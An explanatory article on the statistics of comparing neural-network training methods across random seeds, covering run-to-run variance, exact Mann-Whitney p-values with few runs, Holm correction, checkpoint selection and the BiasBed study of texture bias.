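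For tasks with two labels, Jordan derives a formula for estimating the variance in test accuracy between runs without repeated training. The variance is roughly the average error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. With 10% errors on 1,000 test examples, the accuracies of equally good networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The formula assumes that, for example, about 30% of the pictures that 30% of runs classify as waterbirds really are waterbirds. That assumption is likely to fail where a shortcut causes most runs to make the same mistake.

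Real differences between runs are larger on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on five kinds of image.

| Test pictures | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
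| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 points |

A network that does unusually well on sketches may therefore be slightly better at recognising them, but the advantage largely disappears on other kinds of picture. Accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on artistic renditions, many of which are sketches, and about 0.1% of the variation on ObjectNet.

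Jordan's other exception is unstable training. In 1,000 fine-tunings of the larger version of BERT, true accuracy on a test of paraphrases had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller version. Training the larger model several times and keeping the best copy can therefore produce a better model, while doing the same with the smaller one mostly selects for chance differences in validation scores.

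Le and Cao repeated the split-half test for their robustness measure, with 50 images in each half. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for handwritten digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. So a lucky seed's advantage can be real in one dataset and mostly disappear in another. Even a real advantage is specific to that network and is not evidence that the training method is better.

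### The error that more runs cannot remove

Tests of shortcuts often depend on a small group of examples. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of $n$ examples, the standard error from the choice of examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 85% accuracy on 180 minority examples, the standard error is 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. Averaging over more runs reduces this error only partly, because every run is evaluated on the same 180 examples. If they happen to be harder than usual, every score will be too low.

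McCoy and colleagues found that training runs can have much in common. All 100 of their models got the same 6,526 of 9,815 ordinary sentence pairs right and the same 526 wrong. Further runs would add almost no information about these pairs, which make up 72% of the total.

Let $V$ be the variance, across examples, of the share of runs that get each example right. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs. The average score over $R$ runs then has a variance of

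$$\frac{V}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{a(1-a)-V-\sigma^2}{nR}.$$

Adding runs shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose that, in proportions similar to those McCoy and colleagues found, every run gets the same 120 of the 180 examples right and the same 10 wrong, and has a 66% chance of getting each of the other 50 right. Average accuracy is then 85%, and $V$ is about 0.065. The table shows the standard error of the average score, first if all runs are equally good and then if their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points.

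| Runs | Equally good runs | True accuracy varies by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

Testing two methods on the same examples removes some of the shared error, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Some error remains, since the set may contain too many of the examples that one method handles better than the other. Reducing that error requires more test examples.

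Adding test examples makes the measurement of each network more precise, but it does not make the networks more alike. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, with equal numbers for each accent. The confidence interval for a single run's ratio of the highest accent-group error rate to the lowest became nine times narrower. The ratio's standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

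## What can a Mann-Whitney test show with only a few runs?

Runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by several points, so an apparent difference between two training methods may be due to lucky seeds. The Mann-Whitney U test helps judge whether it is by comparing every run of one method with every run of the other. Nugent and Deng chose it in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) to compare the worst errors of vision models because the test makes no assumption about how the results are distributed. With very few runs, however, it can detect only large differences, and with three runs of each method it can never give a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold.

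### Counting pairs

Suppose there are $m$ runs with augmentation, with scores $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and $n$ baseline runs, with scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which the augmented run scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\mathbf{1}(y_j>x_i)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(y_j=x_i)\right].$$

The null hypothesis is that augmentation makes no difference, so all the scores come from the same distribution. Every arrangement of the labels B (baseline) and A (augmented), from lowest score to highest, is then equally likely. With two runs of each kind, the six arrangements are BBAA, BABA, BAAB, ABBA, ABAB and AABB, and their values of $U$ are 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. In general there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ arrangements.

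A recursion counts how many of them give each value of $U$. If the highest score of all belongs to an augmented run, that run wins all $n$ of its pairs. If it belongs to a baseline run, the augmented runs win none of their pairs with it. Removing the highest run therefore gives

$$N(u;m,n)=N(u-n;\,m-1,n)+N(u;\,m,n-1),$$

where $N(u;m,n)$ is the number of arrangements with $U=u$. When either group is empty, there is one arrangement, with $U=0$. Dividing the counts by $\binom{m+n}{m}$ gives the exact distribution of $U$ under the null hypothesis.

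Take an invented example with five runs of each kind and these worst-group accuracies:

- Baseline: 61, 64, 66, 70 and 72%.
- Augmented: 65, 69, 71, 74 and 75%.

The average is 66.6% without augmentation and 70.8% with it, a gain of 4.2 points. The standard deviation within each group is a little over 4 points, and dividing the gain by it gives an effect size $d$ of about 1. The five augmented runs score higher than 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the five unaugmented runs, so $U=19$ out of a possible 25.

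The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The test is two-sided, so it also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, unless the researchers committed to one direction beforehand. With five runs of each kind, there are 252 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups.

| Pairs won, out of 25 | Arrangements with exactly this many | With this many or more | Two-sided p |
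|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 23 | 2 | 4 | 0.032 |
| 22 | 3 | 7 | 0.056 |
| 21 | 5 | 12 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 7 | 19 | 0.15 |
| 19 | 9 | 28 | 0.22 |

The exact p-value is 56/252, or about 0.22. A gain of 4.2 points in worst-group accuracy would be worth having, but if augmentation had no effect, a rank difference at least this large would still appear in more than a fifth of experiments. To reach significance at 0.05, the augmented runs would have to score higher in at least 23 of the 25 pairs.

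### The smallest possible p-value

The most extreme result is complete separation, where every run in one group beats every run in the other. Only two orderings of the runs do this, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than $2/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The last column of the next table uses the Holm correction, explained below, to give the largest number of comparisons a study can make with complete separation still being significant.

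| Runs in each group | Smallest two-sided p | Pairs needed for p below 0.05 | Most comparisons under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Impossible | None |
| 4 | 0.029 | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 23 of 25 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 31 of 36 | 23 |
| 11 | 0.000003 | 91 of 121 | Over 17,000 |

With three runs of each kind, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test cannot reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, however large the effect is. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, averaged three seeds for each version of their X-ray augmentation, so a test comparing two versions could not have been significant. A non-significant result from so few runs is not evidence that augmentation failed.

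Many programs can hide this limit by replacing the exact distribution with a normal approximation. For three runs against three with complete separation, the simplest approximation gives p = 0.0495, which looks significant, but the exact value is 0.10. The usual continuity correction raises the approximate value to 0.08. The choice matters less with more runs. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a study of simulated flies, complete separation of 20 against 20 has an approximate p-value of 0.00000007 and an exact one thousands of times smaller, but both are so far below 0.05 that the conclusion is the same.

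With eleven runs in each group, as in Tanaka and colleagues' augmentation study, winning 75% of the pairs is enough for a significant result. Nugent and Deng report a comparison that was not significant with five seeds but gave p below 0.002 with fifteen. They take significance to mean that one method consistently ranks better. That is fair with five runs per method, since one method must win 92% of the pairs, but it becomes too strong as the number of runs grows.

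### Several comparisons at once

At a threshold of 0.05, about one useless method in twenty will appear to work. A study that tests several methods, datasets or measures therefore needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The reinforcement learning tutorial *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

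The Holm correction gives the same protection and is less strict. It sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that comparison and all the remaining ones count as non-significant.

If a researcher tests one augmentation on two datasets, with four runs in each group, the smaller of the two p-values must be below 0.025 for either comparison to be significant. The lowest possible p-value with four runs per group is 0.029, so neither comparison can be significant, even if both show complete separation.

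In *From Digital to Physical Reservoir Computing*, Visentin, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) simulated soft robots whose movements served as part of a computer. They compared robots optimised for this purpose with two less optimised versions, running each version four times for each of 16 combinations of task and size. With so few runs, the smallest possible p-value in their one-sided tests was 1/70, or 0.0143, and they warn that this limits the test's resolution.

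Of the paper's 32 comparisons, 26 had p below 0.05, but the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Under the Holm correction, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0016, so none of the 26 would survive. Together, the results are still strong evidence that the optimisation helped. Of the 16 comparisons against the unoptimised robots, 13 had the lowest possible p-value, which chance alone would produce in about one comparison in 70. But four runs cannot establish a benefit for any particular task and size.

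One of the six failures shows how far averages and ranks can diverge. On an algae classification task, the largest optimised robots averaged 53.1% accuracy and the unoptimised ones 45.4%. The one-sided p-value for that gain of nearly eight points was 0.24, because the optimised run scored higher in only 11 of the 16 pairings of an optimised run with an unoptimised one. The unoptimised runs had a standard deviation of 17 points.

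### A difference large enough for five runs

A Mann-Whitney test can detect a large effect with five runs per group. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, compared a plain network with an equivariant one, which has rotational symmetry built in. Wang trained five networks of each kind on scenes within a 90-degree range of orientations, then used them to turn a simulated block to a target angle. Wang measured how much the error in the block's final angle grew when the whole scene had an orientation outside that range.

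The changes were −3.8, −1.0, −0.3, −0.1 and +0.3 degrees for the equivariant networks, and +4.5, +7.1, +10.3, +10.7 and +15.2 degrees for the plain networks. The plain network had the higher value in all 25 pairs, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The averages differ by 10.5 degrees, and $d$ is about 3.4, compared with 1 in the invented example.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the difference. Wang proves that rotating the scene cannot change an equivariant network's relative error in predicting the next state, provided that the rules of the simulated world also stay the same under rotation. In five runs on the same simulator, the ratio of error on unfamiliar views to error on familiar ones was 1.00 every time for the equivariant network and between 9.8 and 15.2 for the plain one. The constant ratio of 1.00 confirms that the code works as intended. The plain network's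 results show that an ordinary network does not learn the symmetry by itself from a narrow range of views.

The plain networks trained without rotated copies of the scenes, so this comparison doesn't test architecture against augmentation. When Wang added rotations covering every orientation, the ratio on the tasks fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. Augmentation removed most of the difference, and five runs might not be enough to detect the rest.

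### Reading the result

Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs estimates the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a new run of one method beats a new run of the other. In the invented example, it is 19/25, or 76%. *Sensorimotor behavior* reports Cliff's delta, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. In the example, that is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the probability of superiority is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=1$, this is also 76%.

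The estimated probability of superiority is much less precise than it would be with 25 independent pairs, because each run appears in five of the pairs. It also doesn't measure the size of the gain. An augmentation that adds 0.1 points can have a probability of superiority near 100% if the runs hardly vary, while one that adds four points on average may have 76%. A paper should therefore report the gain in points as well.

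The test assumes that runs are independent, but it does not require normal distributions or equal spacing between scores. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, not merely that their averages or medians are equal. This matters when augmentation makes training more stable, as it did in Xing and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Suppose augmentation leaves the median unchanged but makes the runs almost identical, while the baseline runs still vary widely. Each baseline run then has an even chance of falling above or below the whole augmented group. Four baseline runs will all fall on the same side, giving a significant result, with probability $2\times(1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. If the distributions were identical, that would happen only 2.9% of the time.

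Ties are common when the worst group is small. With 50 test pictures, accuracy can change only in steps of two points. *OQMD* (2026), a study of quantum classifiers, has tied accuracies for the same reason. The table of exact p-values assumes no ties, but listing every way of assigning the observed scores to the two sets of runs still gives the exact p-value. Suppose the lowest augmented run ties with the highest baseline run and the two sets don't otherwise overlap. Swapping the tied runs leaves the test statistic unchanged, so the number of equally extreme arrangements doubles. With five runs of each kind, p rises from 0.008 to 0.016. With four, this single tie raises p from 0.029 to 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

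The test is harder to interpret when results fall into two clusters, as Tartaglini and colleagues found. Suppose the baseline runs score 60, 95, 96, 97 and 98%, and the augmented runs score 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94%. The baseline scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, but augmentation has the higher average, 92.0% against 89.2%, because one baseline run scored only 60%. Both summaries are correct, and which is more useful depends on how many networks someone can train. Someone who can train several and keep the best may prefer the baseline, while someone who can train only one may prefer augmentation.

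Fisher's exact test can compare the numbers of failed runs directly, but it also needs more than a few runs. If two of five baseline runs fail and none of five augmented runs do, the two-sided p-value is 0.44.

### What counts as a run

A small p-value is evidence that a difference would appear again after retraining only if the runs are separate trainings. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025), which measures gender bias in language models, reports Mann-Whitney tests with p below 0.01 from five seeds, but those seeds changed only the order of the answer options in the prompt. The result is evidence that a difference between the models does not depend on that order, but not that it would appear again if someone retrained them.

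In a three-dimensional version of the experiment, Wang tested one trained network of each kind on 200 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The difference in how much the networks got worse on unfamiliar scenes had a p-value of at most 0.00005. Testing on more scenes doesn't show how much separately trained networks vary, though, so the separation across five training runs in the block-turning task is better evidence about the architecture, despite its larger p-value.

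*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained with three seeds and tested each trained model on 128 tasks. The smallest difference the study could reliably detect depends on what is treated as an independent unit. It is about 7 points if the outcomes are treated as 384 independent pairs, a figure the paper calls optimistic, but between 8 and 36 points, depending on the comparison, if the three seeds are the units.

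### Welch's t-test and permutation tests

Welch's t-test compares averages instead of ranks. It divides the difference between them by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar y-\bar x}{\sqrt{s_y^2/m+s_x^2/n}},$$

where $s_y$ and $s_x$ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it allows these to differ. It assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normal. In the invented example, $t$ is 1.57 and p is about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.0 to 10.4 points, which is more informative than either p-value. The data are compatible with a slight loss and with a gain of ten points.

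A permutation test can also compare averages, but without assuming a normal distribution. There are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, and the p-value is the fraction of them in which the group averages differ by at least 4.2 points in either direction. Of the 252, 44 meet this condition, so p is 0.17. The Mann-Whitney test is a permutation test that uses ranks instead of scores, and both tests have the same smallest possible p-value when there are no ties.

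Unlike the exact Mann-Whitney test, Welch's t-test has no minimum p-value set by the number of runs. If three baseline runs score 60, 61 and 62% and three augmented runs score 70, 71 and 72%, Welch's test gives p = 0.0003, while the exact Mann-Whitney and permutation tests both give 0.10. The smaller p-value depends on estimating each group's spread from three scores and on assuming that scores are normally distributed. Three runs are a weak check on that assumption because they can easily miss a second cluster of scores.

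A significant result from a small sample can still be wrong. Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms that perform the same, using five seeds for each. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero. This doesn't show that Welch's test is faulty, since it should give a false positive in about one of every twenty comparisons between equally good algorithms. With only five runs, the bootstrap also underestimates the variance of their average by a fifth.

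Some studies pair the runs by seed and analyse the difference within each pair. This helps if the paired runs share much of their random variation, but it leaves fewer arrangements to count. Five pairs allow only $2^5=32$ patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Wang trained the networks in five pairs, so a paired permutation test could not be significant at the 0.05 level, even though every difference had the same sign.

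*AgroVisNet* (2026) describes the same limit in a comparison of plant-disease classifiers. Its network beat six pretrained networks on all five seeds, by averages of 0.33 to 0.61 points. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences, gave p = 0.0625 for each comparison, or 0.375 after Holm correction. Paired t-tests were significant for all six, with corrected p-values of 0.013 or less. In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), the smallest p-value that a paired permutation test can give with five seeds is also 0.0625, which becomes 0.44 after correction for seven comparisons.

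Pairing runs by seed may not help much when testing augmentation, since Jordan's results suggest that a shared seed removes little of the chance variation in long training. Independent runs and an unpaired test are usually the better choice unless there is evidence that pairs are correlated.

### Choosing the best variant before testing it

These p-values are valid only if the researchers chose the comparison before seeing the results. If they try several augmentations and test the one with the highest average against the baseline on the same runs, that augmentation is likely to have had lucky seeds, which the test doesn't account for.

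Choosing the best of several variants can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose twelve variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and the averages are normally distributed with a known spread. Each variant alone would pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level 5% of the time. The best of the twelve would pass about 27% of the time. The figure would be 46% if the twelve tests were independent, but they share one baseline, so random error in its average affects all twelve comparisons in the same direction.

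Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) make this error in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*. Their method resets some of a pretrained network's smallest weights before fine-tuning, to help it learn a new task. They tried twelve variants, combining three proportions of weights with four ways of resetting them, on three networks and three image datasets. For each network and dataset, they picked the variant with the highest average accuracy and used a one-sided Mann-Whitney test to compare it with ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report testing the chosen variant on new runs or correcting for having picked the best of twelve.

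Four of the nine accuracy comparisons had p below 0.05. Two of the four ways of resetting weights consistently did badly, which leaves about six serious candidates. Under the same simple model, the best of six variants with no real benefit would reach p below 0.05 about 19% of the time, so we would expect about two significant results among nine. Four is more than that, but not by enough to be convincing. The smallest p-value was 0.0096, which rises to 0.087 after Holm correction for nine comparisons, even without correcting for the choice of the best variant.

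On brain scans, the smallest network did best with ordinary fine-tuning, and Coetzer and colleagues reversed the direction of the one-sided test after seeing this result. That test was not significant anyway. The paper also reports ten runs per setting, but one of the selected variants trained for an average of 100.667 passes through the data. Ten whole numbers cannot have that average, so the number of runs must have varied. The method may still work, since several average gains are between 0.5 and 2.5 points, but these tests do not establish that it does.

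One remedy is to include the choice of the best variant in the test. In a permutation test, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels of all the runs, pick the best variant after each shuffle, and record its lead over the baseline. The observed lead then has to be larger than nearly all of the recorded ones. A simpler remedy is to choose the variant on one set of runs and test it on new ones.

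*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) illustrates the value of new runs. The study compared a network wired like an animal's nervous system with several control networks. In the first ten seeds, one control led in one of the simulated environments. The study then ran ten more seeds under rules fixed beforehand, and that lead disappeared, with the animal-like network 0.031 ahead (90% interval −0.068 to 0.152). Another control kept its lead in both environments tested, with corrected p-values of at most 0.004 over all twenty seeds.

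## Why did a ten-run study find no significant gain from augmentation against texture bias?

A gain can be much larger than the variation between training runs and still not be significant if the statistical test compares methods across datasets instead of across runs. This happened in a large study of texture bias, a network's tendency to recognise objects by surface patterns instead of shape. One training method raised accuracy on a shape test from 22% to 54%, but no method was significantly better than ordinary training.

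### Stylized ImageNet

The test images described earlier, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The researchers then built a training set called Stylized ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. Their technique runs both pictures through a network and gives the photograph's activations the painting's statistics. If $x$ stands for the photograph's activations in one channel of the network and $x'$ for the painting's, the new activations are

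$$\sigma(x')\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(x'),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A second network turns the result back into a picture. The object's outline mostly survives, but its texture no longer predicts the label. As a check, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These networks had the right label among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of stylised ones.

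A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave an accuracy of 76.7%. The paper reports one accuracy figure per recipe, so the 0.6-point gain over ordinary training could be chance, but the change in shape bias is far too large to be chance.

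### Eight methods, ten runs each

In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with seven methods meant to reduce texture bias. They trained ResNet-50 ten times with each method and tested it on ten datasets.

Four of the methods alter the training pictures. One trains only on Stylized ImageNet. Another, shape-texture debiasing, gives each picture the texture of another and splits the label between the two. The other two are versions of Deep Augmentation, CAE and EDSR, which distort pictures by passing them through an altered image-processing network. The remaining three methods change the network's internal features. SagNet and pAdaIN swap style statistics between pictures, and InfoDrop tends to switch off units that respond to repetitive patterns.

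The table gives means and standard deviations over the runs. For images with conflicting cues, the correct answer is the shape. The last column gives each method's average rank on seven of the datasets, where 1 is best.

| Training | ImageNet | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Conflicting cues | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8 ± 0.2% | 47.3 ± 2.4% | 22.6 ± 3.3% | 22.2 ± 0.9% | 5.4 |
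| pAdaIN | 73.2 ± 0.1% | 43.8 ± 2.2% | 22.3 ± 1.7% | 21.5 ± 0.6% | 7.0 |
| SagNet | 74.2 ± 0.5% | 43.3 ± 1.6% | 25.3 ± 2.0% | 20.0 ± 0.2% | 5.9 |
| InfoDrop | 73.3 ± 0.2% | 47.8 ± 2.8% | 19.0 ± 4.3% | 22.8 ± 0.6% | 5.3 |
| Stylised pictures only | 55.9 ± 0.5% | 46.9 ± 2.8% | 58.4 ± 3.1% | 53.7 ± 1.4% | 4.1 |
| Shape-texture debiasing | 74.4 ± 0.1% | 48.7 ± 2.8% | 30.8 ± 5.1% | 28.9 ± 1.1% | 2.7 |
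| Deep Augmentation (CAE) | 73.7 ± 0.2% | 51.3 ± 3.2% | 34.7 ± 7.4% | 29.9 ± 2.3% | 2.3 |
| Deep Augmentation (EDSR) | 72.8 ± 0.2% | 51.6 ± 1.3% | 31.7 ± 4.6% | 32.4 ± 1.5% | 3.4 |

The three methods that change internal features scored within about two points of ordinary training on images with conflicting cues. The four that alter the images themselves gained between 6.7 and 31.5 points. Stylised training gained the most but lost 18 points on ImageNet, while debiasing gained 6.7 points without losing any on ImageNet.

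### Which version of the network to test

A network changes as it trains, so researchers must choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to test. Kalischek and colleagues tested every network after each pass through the training data (an epoch) and compared three rules. The first, which they call cherry-picking, takes the epoch with the highest score on the test set itself. The second averages the test scores of the last 30 epochs. The third, used in the table above, takes the epoch with the best accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation pictures.

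The choice matters most on edge drawings:

| Training | Epoch with best validation accuracy | Epoch with best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.6% | 32.6% |
| SagNet | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| pAdaIN | 22.3% | 29.0% |
| InfoDrop | 19.0% | 31.7% |

Cherry-picking raised ordinary training's score by 10 points, more than debiasing did under the validation rule. Researchers who pick the best epoch for their own method but use a fairer rule for the baseline could therefore report a large gain from a method that does nothing. InfoDrop's scores under the two rules differ by 12.7 points, although the paper prints the difference as 11.7. On conflicting cues, the same four methods gained between 1.3 and 4.2 points from cherry-picking.

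Validation accuracy is a poor guide to which epoch will do well on edge drawings. Over the last 30 epochs of an ordinary run, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.3 points on ImageNet and about 2 points on edge drawings. Choosing the epoch with the best validation accuracy is therefore close to choosing at random for edge drawings.

Averaging the last 30 epochs smooths out this variation within a run, but not the differences between runs. The ten ordinary runs still had averages between 17.9% and 28.9% on edge drawings. The second and third rules gave similar results overall. On conflicting cues, for example, debiasing scored 29.1% with one and 28.9% with the other.

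### Ranking methods across datasets

To compare the methods over all the datasets at once, Kalischek and colleagues used the Friedman test. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends this test because it doesn't treat a point of accuracy on one dataset as equivalent to a point on another. It ranks the methods on each dataset, using scores already averaged over the runs, and then averages each method's ranks. If $k$ equally good methods are ranked on $N$ datasets, every average rank $R_j$ should be near $(k+1)/2$, which is 4.5 for eight methods. The test measures how far the averages stray from this:

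$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right],\qquad F=\frac{(N-1)\chi_F^2}{N(k-1)-\chi_F^2}.$$

Three of the ten datasets contain pictures made with the same techniques as some of the training pictures. Kalischek and colleagues ran the test with and without those three datasets. $F$ was 7.46 (p = 0.000002) with all ten and 4.98 (p = 0.00045) with the other seven, so the eight methods do not all perform the same.

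The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where CD stands for critical difference and $q$ allows for comparing every pair. For eight methods at the 0.05 level, $q$ is 3.031, so the critical difference is 3.32 ranks with ten datasets and 3.97 with seven. The formula in *BiasBed* has the number of methods and the number of datasets the wrong way round, which would give 4.59 ranks for ten datasets. This seems to be only a misprint. The average ranks of pAdaIN and Deep Augmentation (CAE) differ by 4.3, for example, and the paper gives p = 0.002 for that pair, which fits Demšar's formula but not the printed one.

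On the seven datasets, the best method is 3.1 ranks ahead of ordinary training, less than the critical difference of 3.97 needed for significance. The only significant differences are between pAdaIN and two of the picture-altering methods. ImageNet is one of the seven, even though it involves no shift from the training data. Without it, the gap grows to 3.75 ranks, but the critical difference grows to 4.29, so the gap is still not significant.

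Ranking also discards the size of an effect. Stylised training came first on edge drawings, sketches and conflicting cues, by 24 points in one case, but a lead of a tenth of a point would have earned the same rank. It came last on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for networks. Its average rank of 4.1 is therefore close to the 4.5 expected by chance.

A less strict test is enough if the only question is whether any method beats the baseline. Demšar explains that comparing seven methods with ordinary training requires less correction than comparing all 28 pairs. The critical value falls to 2.690, so the critical difference is 2.95 ranks for ten datasets and 3.52 for seven. The gap of 3.1 is still too small to be significant with seven datasets. For when a study compares every pair, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data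 Sets"* proposes more powerful procedures than Nemenyi's.

Across all ten datasets, Deep Augmentation (CAE) ranks an average of 3.25 places ahead of ordinary training. This lead is significant in the test against a baseline but falls just short of the Nemenyi threshold of 3.32 (p = 0.053). One faulty run may explain the shortfall. On pictures distorted in the same way as its training pictures, nine of this method's runs scored about 63%. The reported average of 61.4% implies that the tenth scored about 45%, close to ordinary training's 44.4%, so it may have been a mislabeled ordinary run. Without that run, the method moves from second to first on silhouettes and its lead grows to 3.35 ranks, just above the threshold. Either way, the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar pictures, because one of the ten datasets uses this method's own distortions.

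### What the ten runs do show

The results are very different when each dataset is taken separately. For each of the same seven datasets, the next table shows how many of the 100 possible pairs of runs debiasing wins against ordinary training.

| Dataset | Gain in points | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.6 | 100 |
| Sketches | 4.5 | 100 |
| Conflicting cues | 6.7 | 100 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 4.6 | 100 |
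| ImageNet-A | 0.7 | 99.5 |
| Edge drawings | 8.2 | 91.5 |
| Silhouettes | 1.4 | 67 |

If all ten runs of one method score higher than all ten runs of the other, the exact Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.00001. Six of the seven gains are significant, even after a Holm correction. The exception is the gain on silhouettes (p is about 0.2), where comparing a single run of each method would reverse their order about a third of the time. Yet the Nemenyi test gives p = 0.505 for the same two methods on the same datasets.

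The first result, based on ten runs, leaves little doubt that debiasing would beat ordinary training again on conflicting cues if someone retrained the networks. The second is a test of whether debiasing would do better on other kinds of picture, and its sample is seven datasets. More runs would make the average ranks more reliable but would not change the critical difference. If the ranks stayed the same, Deep Augmentation's lead of 3.1 would become significant with 12 datasets.

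Even with seven datasets, whether the gain is significant depends on the test. Debiasing beat ordinary training on all seven. A sign test, which only counts wins, gives p = 2/2⁷, or 0.016, but this rises to 0.11 after correcting for the seven methods that Kalischek and colleagues compared with ordinary training. The Nemenyi p-value is so much higher partly because it depends on how many other methods rank between the two being compared, and usually only a few ranked between debiasing and ordinary training.

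Both tests treat the datasets as independent, but they are not. Geirhos and colleagues made the silhouettes, the edge drawings and the shapes in the conflicting-cue images from the same 160 photographs. If those photographs happen to suit one method, that method gains on all three datasets.

| What is repeated | What it helps to predict | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The result after retraining | 10 per method |
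| Test images | The result on new pictures of the same kind | 160 silhouettes, for example |
| Datasets | The result on other kinds of picture | 7, or 10 with the related ones |

The number of images can mislead in the same way. The 1,280 images with conflicting cues combine 160 photographs with only 48 textures, so they carry less information than 1,280 unrelated pictures would. Similarly, Tanaka and colleagues' smaller effects were significant across seeds but not across test landscapes.

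Kalischek and colleagues warn that a non-significant result "should not be misinterpreted as a proof of equality". They add that more datasets might reveal differences that theirs could not. Demšar recommends saying in such cases that the data are not sufficient to reach a conclusion. The ten-run study is therefore weak evidence that augmentation fails against texture bias. It is stronger evidence against the three methods that change internal features, because their scores on conflicting cues varied little between runs and were close to or below those of ordinary training.

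### Later tests of texture bias

More recent studies have mostly changed the way they measure texture bias instead of repeating the comparison on more datasets. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images, leaving it only on the object. This raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training did on the original images. Some of the benefit of stylised training may therefore come from learning to ignore a patterned background, not from recognising shapes better.

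Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the conflicting-cue images they had criticized. It shows shape and texture in separate pictures, has 300 source images for each of 20 classes, and scores a network by how highly the network ranks the right label among all the labels it can output. Three networks trained with shape-focused augmentation differed significantly from a baseline in their preference for shape on the new images (p = 0.018) but not on the old ones (p = 0.181). However, the baseline was a single network, so neither p-value accounts for how much the baseline's preference would have changed with another seed.

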